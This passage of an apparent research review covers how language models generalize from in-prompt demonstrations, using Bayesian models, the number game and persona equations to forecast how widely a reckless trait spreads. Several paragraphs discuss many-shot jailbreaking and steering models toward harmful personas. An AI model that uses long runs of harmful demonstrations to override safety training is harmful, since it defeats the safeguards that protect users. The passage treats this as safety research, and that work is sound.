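With a plain prompt, the models mostly did no better than random answers or a constant "yes". Only GPT-4o improved with three or four examples, and only slightly. Llama answered yes to 85% of the number questions, compared with 24% for people. A bias towards yes makes a model seem to prefer large hypotheses, but it can't explain every failure, since GPT-3.5 answered yes to only 4% of them.

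### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model can't favor the hypothesis "powers of two" if it can't identify which numbers are powers of two. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore tested this ability separately, with questions about single items (is 2 even?) and about whole sets (are 16 and 32 both divisible by 4?). On single numbers, F1 scores ranged from 0.38 for Mistral to 0.98 for GPT-4o. On single cities, all five models scored between 0.81 and 0.91.

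The models seem to have had much of the relevant knowledge without using it. If missing knowledge were the problem, GPT-4o should have shown a clear effect with numbers, and all five models should have shown one with cities, but they didn't. However, GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.78, on whole sets of numbers, so it may sometimes have missed what the examples had in common.

Two other prompts stated the properties explicitly. One gave worked examples, each answered with a yes or no followed by a reason that named a shared property. The other listed the relevant properties of every example and of the number in question, such as that 64 is even, a square, a cube and a power of 2. With this list, GPT-4o agreed more with the smallest rule as the number of examples grew, much as people did, and it answered yes to 25% of the questions. The worked examples had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Among the other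 models, the list helped Llama and Mistral substantially with cities but less with numbers, and Gemma showed no clear pattern.

The team concludes that models can show the effect when they have explicit access to the hypotheses. That seems right, but the list contained exactly the properties that the researchers had chosen as hypotheses, so it gave GPT-4o the set of hypotheses to consider as well as a reminder of the facts.

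Rising agreement with the smallest rule is also weaker evidence for the size principle than it appears, because a learner that ignores size can show the same rise. Suppose such a learner gives equal weight to every rule that fits the examples and accepts a number when at least half of the weight supports it. After the example 15, four rules fit: odd numbers, multiples of 3, multiples of 5, and numbers ending in 5. The learner accepts 27 numbers, and its F1 score with the smallest rule, "ends in 5", is 0.54. After 15 and 35, "multiples of 3" no longer fits, the learner accepts exactly the ten numbers ending in 5, and the score is 1. The score rose only because the second example eliminated a rule, so a clean test would add examples that eliminate no rules.

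The failure with the plain prompt is more informative, because even a learner that ignored size could have shown rising agreement. The models that showed none were probably not weighing these rules at all.

### A reasoning model that barely generalizes from one example

Bazigaran and Sohn tested o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have also surpassed, on all 255 example sets. They asked about each number from 1 to 100 ten times. After a single example, o1-mini accepted almost nothing except that number, while people accepted nearby numbers and some that shared a rule with it, such as multiples of 5. Given two numbers far apart, such as 70 and 15, o1-mini found a common rule, as people did. With four examples, its answers matched Tenenbaum's Bayesian model about as closely as people's did.

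To find where o1-mini and people differed, the researchers removed one part of the Bayesian model at a time. They measured the mismatch with a divergence that ranges from 0 (identical response patterns) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, half of the prior on rules | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
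| Single most probable hypothesis, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

For o1-mini, the best version was maximum likelihood and the worst was the one without the size principle. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and picks the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable, which is always the smallest set that fits. For 15, that is the interval containing only 15. For 70 and 15, it is "multiples of 5", which has 20 numbers, while the shortest interval has 56. This is the size principle without a prior, and it resembles the learner Xu and Tenenbaum warned about, which would never extend a word beyond the objects it had seen.

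However, caution could produce the same answers, since a model that answered no until it had found a pattern would also accept only 15. Much of the advantage of maximum likelihood came from the single-example sets, which can't show whether a preference for small sets grows with more examples.

For people, removing the size principle from the model reduced the divergence from 0.36 to 0.33, and no other removal helped. The fitted full model did better still, at 0.30, but the versions with a part removed were not fitted in the same way. In Tenenbaum's original experiment, however, the size principle clearly improved the fit. People may apply the principle weakly, in which case neither a model that applies it at full strength nor one that omits it would match their judgments. Lake and colleagues' results also suggest this, since people who saw 66 and 78 gave "even numbers" far more weight than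 the full-strength principle allows.

### Whether the two studies agree

One study found that language models follow the size principle too weakly, while the other apparently found that they follow it too strongly. Differences in the models and the scoring explain most of this conflict. GPT-4o showed a clear size-like effect only when its prompt listed the properties or included worked examples that mentioned them, whereas o1-mini reasons by default. The two studies agree where they overlap, as Llama 3 8B often accepted nearly every number in Bazigaran and Sohn's side tests.

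The choice of score matters because a model that accepts only 15 and a model that accepts all 100 numbers both get an F1 score of 0.18 when scored against the rule "ends in 5". By F1, o1-mini's response to one example would count as a failure, although it is an extreme case of the size principle under the Bayesian analysis. Padmanabhan and colleagues also recorded which of the rules that fit the examples best matched the model's answers. This measure separates the two models, because accepting only 15 best matches the smallest rule and accepting every number best matches the largest.

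The studies still appear to disagree about people. In one, people's answers moved towards the smallest rule as they saw more examples. In the other, a model without the size principle described people slightly better than the standard model did. Both findings can be true if much of the movement came from examples ruling out other rules, as with 15 and 35.

### When more evidence should weaken a conclusion

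The size principle also predicts that extra examples can make a broad conclusion less convincing. Suppose people learn that brown bears have an unfamiliar property and consider whether buffalo have it too. They find that conclusion less convincing if they also learn that polar bears and grizzly bears have the property, because three examples that are all bears suggest that the property is specific to bears. Similarly, eight reckless answers that are all about money would suggest that the recklessness is specific to money.

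Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, gave this pair of arguments to GPT-4. Its reply slightly favored the argument with three bears, on the grounds that more animals meant more evidence. But this was one reply to one question, and Han and colleagues describe such replies as little more than anecdotal.

The systematic test covered a different case, in which the extra animal comes from outside the original category. People tended to think that "flies have the property" supports "bees have it" better than "flies and orangutans have the property" does. This preference was statistically significant in two of three subject areas. GPT-4 (March 2023 version) significantly preferred the argument with the extra animal in all three. When the conclusion was about a whole category, such as all birds, GPT-4's preference matched people's in two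 areas and was unclear in the third.

Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may fail to reason about how someone chose the evidence. The example with flies and orangutans is poor support for this, because any ordinary category that contains both also contains bees. GPT-4's preference is therefore defensible and arguably better than people's. The example with bears would be a much better test, but it would have to be run with many more items and on a current model.

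GPT-4 generally treated varied examples of mammals and birds as stronger evidence than similar ones, but the people in the same study did not. For example, GPT-4 judged that hippos and hamsters support a conclusion about all mammals better than hippos and rhinos do.

### Reasoning models in 2026

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models, none released after April 2026. In one number-game question that the paper describes in detail, only 18% of 11 people thought 41 was likely after seeing 15, 39 and 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged it likely in every run, because all the numbers were odd. Newer models have since surpassed these three.

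Only one of Tenenbaum's 33 rules fits those examples, so the question can't show whether the models prefer smaller rules. The models' answers do suggest that they ignored intervals. The interval from 15 to 39 excludes 41 and has 25 members, half as many as the odd numbers. Under strong sampling, three examples therefore favour it over "odd numbers" by 8 to 1. Any one interval starts with a low prior, but a learner that considered intervals would have had a reason to be less sure about 41. Wu and colleagues chose the question because the gap between models and people was large, so the question isn't typical.

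They also found that repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. The spread was 72% of the human figure for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 10% for Claude Opus. This matters for forecasts of breadth because a model that averages over hypotheses, with a 25% weight on the broad disposition, would answer recklessly 25% of the time, while a model that commits to one hypothesis would do so either nearly always or almost never. A 25% forecast could then be right on average over many sets of demonstrations but wrong for each set.

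Reasoning does not reliably lead to the right narrow rule, either. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer the rules of four games, some with hidden or exceptional rules. On one such rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. A trait limited to one domain, such as "reckless, but only about money", is a similar kind of exceptional rule.

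### From judging membership to showing a trait

Nearly all these experiments ask a model to judge something, such as whether a program will produce 41 or which argument is stronger. When the prompt contains reckless demonstrations and a user asks about loneliness, the model answers the user without being asked to judge whether recklessness extends to that topic.

A model could therefore apply the size principle when it reasons about the examples but not when it just continues the pattern. GPT-4o's results tentatively support this, because the model showed a clear effect only when the prompt drew attention to the properties. If the same is true of traits, a model that answers immediately should behave as if the demonstrations were weak samples and generalize broadly. A model that reasons first might notice that every example concerns money and generalize less.

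Showing a model how to reason might not solve this. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), eight worked demonstrations improved models' hypotheses on harder problems when the demonstrations were as complex as the test problems, but simpler demonstrations did not significantly improve them. The paper concerns a preference for simple hypotheses, which can conflict with a preference for hypotheses that cover fewer cases. For example, "even numbers" is simpler than "powers of two" but covers far more numbers.

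Researchers can also measure generalization without asking for a judgement. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues mixed sentences about eight invented entities into the continued pre-training data of small open models. The entities formed a hierarchy, which the text revealed only through their shared properties. The team then taught the models a new property of one entity and measured the probability they gave to that property for other entities. The property spread more to an entity in the same category than to those in other categories, and this difference vanished when the training text left out the shared properties. With the same amount of data, the property spread less in larger models.

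So models can generalize along categories when they only predict text. But Sobotka and colleagues did not compare one example from a category with several, which a test of the size principle requires. One could adapt their method by using larger categories and teaching the model the property for one, two or four members.

### A test with stated sampling

For prompted traits, the most direct test would keep the demonstrations identical and change only the explanation of how someone chose them. The experimenter would show one, two, four or eight reckless answers about money, then ask a question on another topic in a new conversation each time. A note before the demonstrations would state that the assistant has a particular way of answering, which may apply to some topics or to all of them. The note would not describe the trait, since the word "reckless" could produce the behaviour by itself.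 It would end in one of three ways:

- **Topic chosen in advance:** the authors work for a bank and wanted questions about money.
- **One random topic:** the authors drew one topic at random from those to which the assistant's way of answering applies, and took every example from it.
- **Random topic each time:** the authors made a new draw from those topics for every example.

Drawing demonstrations at random from all the assistant's conversations would not work as a strong-sampling condition. Users ask about money equally often whether or not the trait is limited to money, so eight money questions would be equally likely under both hypotheses.

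With the invented priors and 20 topics from the earlier calculation, the three notes predict very different out-of-domain rates:

| Demonstrations about money | Topic chosen in advance | One random topic | Random topic each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 77% | 31% | 7% |
| 4 | 81% | 31% | 5% |
| 8 | 81% | 31% | 5% |

The priors affect the exact rates but not the order of the columns. Only the last column should show the rate falling from one demonstration to several, as Xu and Tenenbaum found with Dalmatians. If the rate fell under all three notes, the cause would be something other than sampling, such as the model becoming fixed on the subject of money.

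The demonstrations should remain ordinary conversation turns in every condition, because Liu and colleagues found far less misalignment when they presented the same advice as quoted documents. The experimenter should also measure the in-domain rate under each note, since a note that made the model more careful about everything would lower the out-of-domain rate without reducing breadth. Repeating the experiment with a harmless trait, such as using old names for birds, would show whether safety training had affected the result.

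The differences could be much smaller than in the table, as they were for people in Navarro and colleagues' experiments. An experimenter would need about 3,500 independent answers in each condition, spread over many different questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 27%.

The experimenter should ask the model directly, in separate copies of each conversation, whether the assistant's way of answering applies to questions about loneliness. Where a model allows it, the experimenter should run both versions with reasoning on and off. If the model's judgements followed the notes but its behaviour did not, a forecaster should assume weak sampling when predicting the behaviour, even if the model could explain well why eight questions about money were suspicious.

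## Updating as demonstrations accumulate in a prompt

A prompt can hold hundreds of demonstrations, and a trait that hardly shows after two may dominate after fifty. A forecast therefore needs a curve of the trait's rate against the number of demonstrations. The best-developed curves come from the idea of implicit Bayesian inference, in which a model's predictions behave like an average over latent concepts, weighted by each concept's posterior probability given the prompt.

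### Text generated from latent concepts

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why a model trained only to predict text can learn from examples in its prompt. For instance, when its prompt stated that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 could complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

Their answer is that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography can predict its next word better. In their theory, each document begins with a random draw of a latent concept $\theta$ from a prior, and the concept determines which words tend to follow which. (Formally, each concept is a hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states follow one another at random and produce the words.) A model that has learned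 this process perfectly predicts by averaging over the concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

This is the hypothesis averaging of the number game, except that the concepts and their priors come from pre-training instead of a psychologist's list.

A list of examples is an odd document, though. In a biography, "German" rarely comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi", and jumps like this could make the prompt look less probable under the right concept than under a wrong one. Xie and colleagues worked out when the right concept $\theta^*$ wins anyway. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is its prior ratio times $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the wrong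 concept's weight shrinks to nothing. This happens when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up how differently the two concepts predict each of the $k$ tokens in an example. The right side bounds the error that the jumps between examples can introduce. If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The theorem also requires that pre-training included the right concept, that this concept gives the prompt a non-zero probability, and that the separator between examples doesn't strongly favour any concept.

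Each concept generates both the question and the answer, so the sum on the left covers both, and the theory assumes strong sampling.

Xie and colleagues also considered concepts that are too similar to satisfy the condition. They proved that the resulting error is small and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, because concepts that are hard to distinguish give similar answers. But this guarantee covers only test questions from the same source as the examples. Confusing "be reckless about money" with "be reckless" does not affect the answer to another question about money, but the two concepts give opposite answers to a question about loneliness, which the guarantee does not cover.

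To test the theory, they generated an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents (about ten million tokens) from five concepts and trained small networks on it. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. They lost this ability when the training documents all came from one concept, and when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. They also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. If large models had the same limitation, they could never infer a persona from a prompt if it was absent from pre-training, such as someone who belongs to the nineteenth century only when naming birds.

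### An equation for the strength of a persona

The theorem describes what happens with infinitely many examples, whereas a forecaster wants to know what happens with 4 or 40. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, supply an equation for this. It compares two hypotheses: a persona $c$, such as psychopathy, and its complement $c'$, which covers every other way of behaving. After $N$ demonstrations of the persona, the log odds are

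$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The terms have the following meanings:

- $b$ is the log prior odds. It is negative for a persona that the model would not adopt unprompted.
- $a\,m$ is the effect of steering. Here $m$ is the multiple of the steering direction that the experimenter adds, and $a$ measures how strongly the log odds respond. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior.
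- $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is the evidence from the demonstrations. In ordinary Bayesian updating, each matching answer would add the same amount, for a total of $\gamma N$. But earlier experiments with long prompts had found that later examples improve a model's predictions less than early ones, so the equation includes a discount. When $\alpha$ is 0 there is no discount, and as it approaches 1 the later examples add almost nothing.

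The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the log odds $z$ into the probability that the model answers as the persona would.

Suppose that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering. These values are only illustrative.

| Demonstrations | Log odds | Probability of a persona-matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.998 |

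The first demonstration adds 1.5 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.19. The probability still climbs steeply in the middle of the range, so an experimenter who stopped at four demonstrations might conclude that the model is unlikely to adopt the persona.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover, the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more probable than its complement:

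$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example, $N^* = (6/1.5)^2 = 16$. Steering that adds 1.5 to the log odds lowers $N^*$ to 9, and steering that subtracts 1.5 raises it to 25.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with five persona datasets: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 questions that ask whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 answered questions followed by a new one, and the team recorded the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to the new question. They did this at 33 steering strengths, with 100 random prompts for each condition.

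They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the averages, then predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the predicted crossovers correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results, though the correlation for crossovers in Qwen-2.5-7B was only 0.91. The larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after a few examples, and the equation fitted it equally well (0.98).

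These correlations show that the equation interpolates very well, but not that it could predict the curve for a new trait. The held-out data differed from the fitted data only in steering strength, so the fit had already used the same persona and the same range of prompt lengths. The parameters seem to vary between traits. Narcissism took more demonstrations than the other four personas and responded less to steering, perhaps because each of its examples carried weaker evidence. The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits that the model already favoured, such as an interest in science. The steering term also works only within limits, since very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance.

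Another test used a task instead of a persona. The examples labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels swapped. Llama learned the swapped labels, though it needed many more examples than for the personas. The equation's predictions correlated with Llama's answers at 0.96. Swapped labels must be rare in ordinary text, so large models seem better than the small networks of Xie and colleagues at inferring unfamiliar rules.

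An average over 100 prompts can also hide what happens in each one. In an earlier paper, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3.5 increasingly long sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern and asked whether the process was random. Its answer switched abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random" at some length. They suggest that the model acts on its single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging. But averaging can also look abrupt, because each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of a fixed pattern over a fair coin. A perfect Bayesian would therefore go from 5% to 95% confidence in about nine flips.

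### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a similar curve directly from Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, it has one task that the examples demonstrate and one alternative. After $n$ examples, the probability of another answer of the demonstrated kind is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

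Here $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the priors of the two tasks, $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of such an answer under each task, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 0.01, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 under that task and 0.05 under the other. With $K = 1$, the predicted probability of the answer rises from 6% with no examples to 18%, 70% and 89% after one, two and three. With $K = 0.25$, the same rise takes four times as many examples.

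The log odds of the demonstrated task are $\log(\rho_+/\rho_-) + Kn\log(P_+/P_-)$, which is the belief-dynamics equation without steering or a discount. But the predicted probability levels off at $P_+$ rather than 1, which suits traits that a model shows only some of the time even when it has fully adopted them.

Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with three curves with no Bayesian derivation. For small models trained on the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average probability for the Bayesian law, 6.2% for a power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for a bounded power law. This advantage matters for predicting a model's behavior on long prompts from its behavior on short ones. When they fitted the curves to all the data from seven real models, however,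 the Bayesian law's error was 16.3% and the logistic curve's was 16.0%, and most of the differences between the four curves were not statistically significant. Because other curves fit equally well, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training lowered the fitted prior of harmful behaviour, but the posterior still rose to its ceiling after enough demonstrations. This would explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a very long prompt full of harmful answers overcomes a model's safety training. In the illustration above, lowering $b$ from −6 to −9 would delay the crossover from 16 demonstrations to 36 but not prevent it. The effect on breadth would depend on whether safety training lowers the priors of the narrow rule and the broad disposition by the same factor,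 which a curve for one behaviour can't show.

### Fit against complexity

Both equations take the prior as given. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use an equation of the same form to explain why a network trained on a task learns from prompts in one way rather than another. In one of their tasks, a small network reads a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. Its training sequences come from $D$ different urns. The network could memorize those urns and infer which one produced the sequence, or it could count the colours seen so far, a method that works for any urn.

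After $N$ training steps (not demonstrations), the log odds of memorizing over the general method are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs and taking the smallest file size. They then fitted three parameters ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$) to a series of 11 training runs at a time. In the urn task, the rank correlation between the equation's predictions and the networks' averaged 0.97.

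Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage of memorizing, so the equation favours the general method. That advantage grows with training and eventually exceeds the penalty, but this takes much longer when there are many urns to remember. Larger networks behaved as if the penalty were smaller.

File size is an independent measure of the kind the argument about the birds-only persona lacked, but nobody can yet write a persona as a short program and compress it. When two rules fit the data equally well, $\Delta L$ is zero, so more training never helps the more complex rule, as in the earlier argument from description length.

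Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, because each of the two methods is optimal for a different prior. A convincing test should therefore not depend on the prior.

### Tests that hold for any prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property as such a test. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. If a Bayesian learner imagines the next observation according to its own predictions and updates on it, its prediction should not change on average, whatever its prior, because imagined data contain no new information. For example, a learner that starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely, then sees one head, gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. If it imagines that flip, it has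 a 2/3 chance of imagining heads and moving to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of imagining tails and moving to 1/2, so its average prediction is still 2/3.

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian by giving six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, a series of observations and letting them continue it. When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent when the continuation was 100 flips long. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed one of the main tests, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short descriptions of patients with symptoms and diseases. The team concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

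That conclusion is correct for exact Bayesian inference, at least in these older models. But the test concerns what happens when a model reads its own output, while a forecaster usually wants to predict a single answer after demonstrations that someone else wrote. The failures matter more in long conversations, where a reckless answer from the model stays in the prompt and works as another demonstration. The trait could then gradually strengthen or weaken without any new evidence from the user.

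Order effects raise a similar objection, because a Bayesian learner that treats the demonstrations as interchangeable should ignore their order. Xie and colleagues found that even in their own artificial language, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that these failures have a measurable cost, and that the cost is often small. Let $b$ now stand for the ideal Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ for the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ for the average of those predictions over all orders. Then

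$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

The left side is the average extra log loss from using the model instead of the ideal learner. Log loss is higher when a predictor gave less probability to what happened. $J$ is the part of the extra loss that comes from reading the examples in one particular order. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if order makes no difference.

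After 256 coin flips, the average penalty was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. With that much data, a Bayesian and someone who uses the observed frequency make nearly the same predictions, so the comparison is more informative after four flips. At that point, both models' predictions, averaged over the order of the flips, were clearly closer to the Bayesian's than to the observed frequency, which would give tails a probability of zero after four heads.

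Order mattered much more in some tasks than in others. For exam questions with eight worked examples, averaging over 16 orders improved Qwen's log loss by only 0.002. For factual questions with passages of evidence in the prompt, the improvement was 0.10 per token.

The reply holds for prediction in general, but log loss penalizes errors on rare traits only lightly. If the true out-of-domain rate is 1% and a forecaster predicts 3%, the expected penalty is about 0.013 bits, less than the 0.020 bits above, even though the forecast of breadth is three times the true rate. Measuring the rates with the demonstrations in several random orders removes the error that comes from using a single order.

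### Biased starting points

The ideal calculation for coin flips is known, so they can also be used to separate a bad prior from bad updating. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often start with a biased prior but then update roughly as they should. Most of the remaining error came from the prior. Example flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If this holds for traits, an instruction to be careful may do little to offset a long list of reckless answers.

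A biased prior does not harm the belief-dynamics equation, because the equation estimates $b$ from the model's behaviour. Faulty updating would be a bigger problem, and *BayesBench* (2026) reports some. It showed models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and asked for a prediction after each. If $h$ of the first $t$ flips were heads, the ideal probability that the next flip is heads is $(1+h)/(2+t)$. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often kept theirs too close to one half, and larger models often moved theirs almost to 0 or 1.

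The prompt may be partly responsible for the overconfidence, because it asked the models to predict the next flip. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess is heads on every flip, so a model that always gives its best guess will look overconfident even if its estimate of the coin is accurate. If models responded to demonstrations of a trait in a similar way, the trait would jump from rare to near-universal around the crossover, faster than Bayes' rule implies.

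### Posterior weights inside the model

All this evidence comes from outputs. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the posterior in the internal activity itself. They trained small networks on sequences from a few known sources, such as several loaded dice. For each source they calculated a task vector, which is the network's average internal state after a long sequence from that source, measured relative to the overall average. Partway through a sequence, the state $h_t$ was approximately a mixture of these vectors:

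$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for source $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the latest token. The mixing weights $\beta_{t,k}$ sum to one, and they closely followed the true posterior probabilities of the sources. When Yan and colleagues set the weights to other values, the network's predictions moved towards the mixture those values specified, so the weights causally influence the output.

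Networks trained on many different sources could also handle new ones, but did so in a separate part of the internal state, nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Removing that part eliminated 85 to 100% of the benefit of context on new sources, but at most 4% on familiar ones. This may explain why the networks of Xie and colleagues, which were trained on only five concepts, failed completely on new ones. The result also means a posterior over familiar personas could miss a narrow rule that a model infers from scratch.

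Yan and colleagues then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with three personas. As the prompt grew from 0 to 128 statements by one persona, the weight on that persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This is suggestive, but nobody knows the true posterior for a persona, and the analysis allowed only three possibilities whose weights had to sum to one. Yan and colleagues also did not test whether changing these persona weights changes Llama's behaviour.

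### From adopting a trait to spreading it

These models of personas have a more basic limit for forecasting breadth. The belief-dynamics equation compares one persona with its complement, and the demonstrations and test questions come from the same dataset, so it predicts how strongly a model adopts a trait on that kind of question but not how far the trait spreads. With the finance demonstrations, it could not distinguish "reckless about money" from "reckless about everything", because both personas give reckless answers about money. Two models could follow identical curves on finance questions even if only one of them remained careful on questions about loneliness. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only binary concepts, and leave larger sets to future work.

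The equation can be extended by giving the narrow rule and the broad disposition separate terms, each measured against the ordinary careful assistant. Without steering, their log odds are

$$\ell_{\text{narrow}} = b_{\text{narrow}} + \gamma_{\text{narrow}} N^{1-\alpha} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{broad}} = b_{\text{broad}} + \gamma_{\text{broad}} N^{1-\alpha}$$

If each hypothesis always produces the trait where it applies, both contribute to the in-domain rate but only the broad disposition contributes to the out-of-domain rate:

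$$p_{\text{in}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{narrow}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{broad}}}}{1 + e^{\ell_{\text{narrow}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{broad}}}} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{out}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{broad}}}}{1 + e^{\ell_{\text{narrow}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{broad}}}}$$

With baselines near zero, breadth is the second rate divided by the first. The careful assistant cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{breadth} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{broad}} - \ell_{\text{narrow}})}}$$

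Breadth therefore also follows a logistic curve. The difference between the two priors sets its starting point, and it changes only if the demonstrations support one hypothesis more than the other. Under weak sampling, $\gamma_{\text{narrow}}$ equals $\gamma_{\text{broad}}$ for demonstrations on a single topic, so breadth stays constant however many there are. If the shared topic counts as evidence, $\gamma_{\text{narrow}}$ is larger and breadth falls as demonstrations accumulate. The discount makes this fall more gradual than in the earlier three-hypothesis illustration, where every demonstration counted in full.

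For example, we can keep $b_{\text{broad}} = -6$, $\gamma_{\text{broad}} = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and set $b_{\text{narrow}}$ to −7.1, so that the priors favour the broad disposition by three to one. The table compares a model that gives no weight to the shared topic ($\gamma_{\text{narrow}} = 1.5$) with one that gives it a little ($\gamma_{\text{narrow}} = 1.8$).

| Demonstrations | In-domain, topic ignored | Out-of-domain, topic ignored | Breadth, topic ignored | In-domain, topic counted | Out-of-domain, topic counted | Breadth, topic counted |
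|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 5% | 0.75 | 7% | 5% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 57% | 43% | 0.75 | 68% | 32% | 0.47 |
| 64 | 99.8% | 75% | 0.75 | 99.9% | 21% | 0.21 |

The two models' in-domain columns are so similar that the original equation would fit both models well, but after 64 demonstrations the models' breadths are 0.75 and 0.21.

The persona experiments didn't produce the data needed to fit the extended equation. After each prompt, the experimenter would have to ask about the demonstrated topic and about unrelated ones, in separate copies of the conversation. This would give two rates for each number of demonstrations. The equation has five unknowns (two priors, two strengths of evidence and $\alpha$), so one prompt length, such as the finance prompt's eight demonstrations, is not enough. At least three lengths are needed, and a dozen would also make it possible to check whether the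 curve has the right shape.

The prompt lengths tested should extend well past the crossover. Reliably distinguishing the two models in the table would take roughly 320 independent out-of-domain answers per model at around 16 demonstrations, but only about 15 at 64 demonstrations. Breadth can keep changing after the in-domain rate nears 100%, so stopping there would miss the most informative part of the curve.

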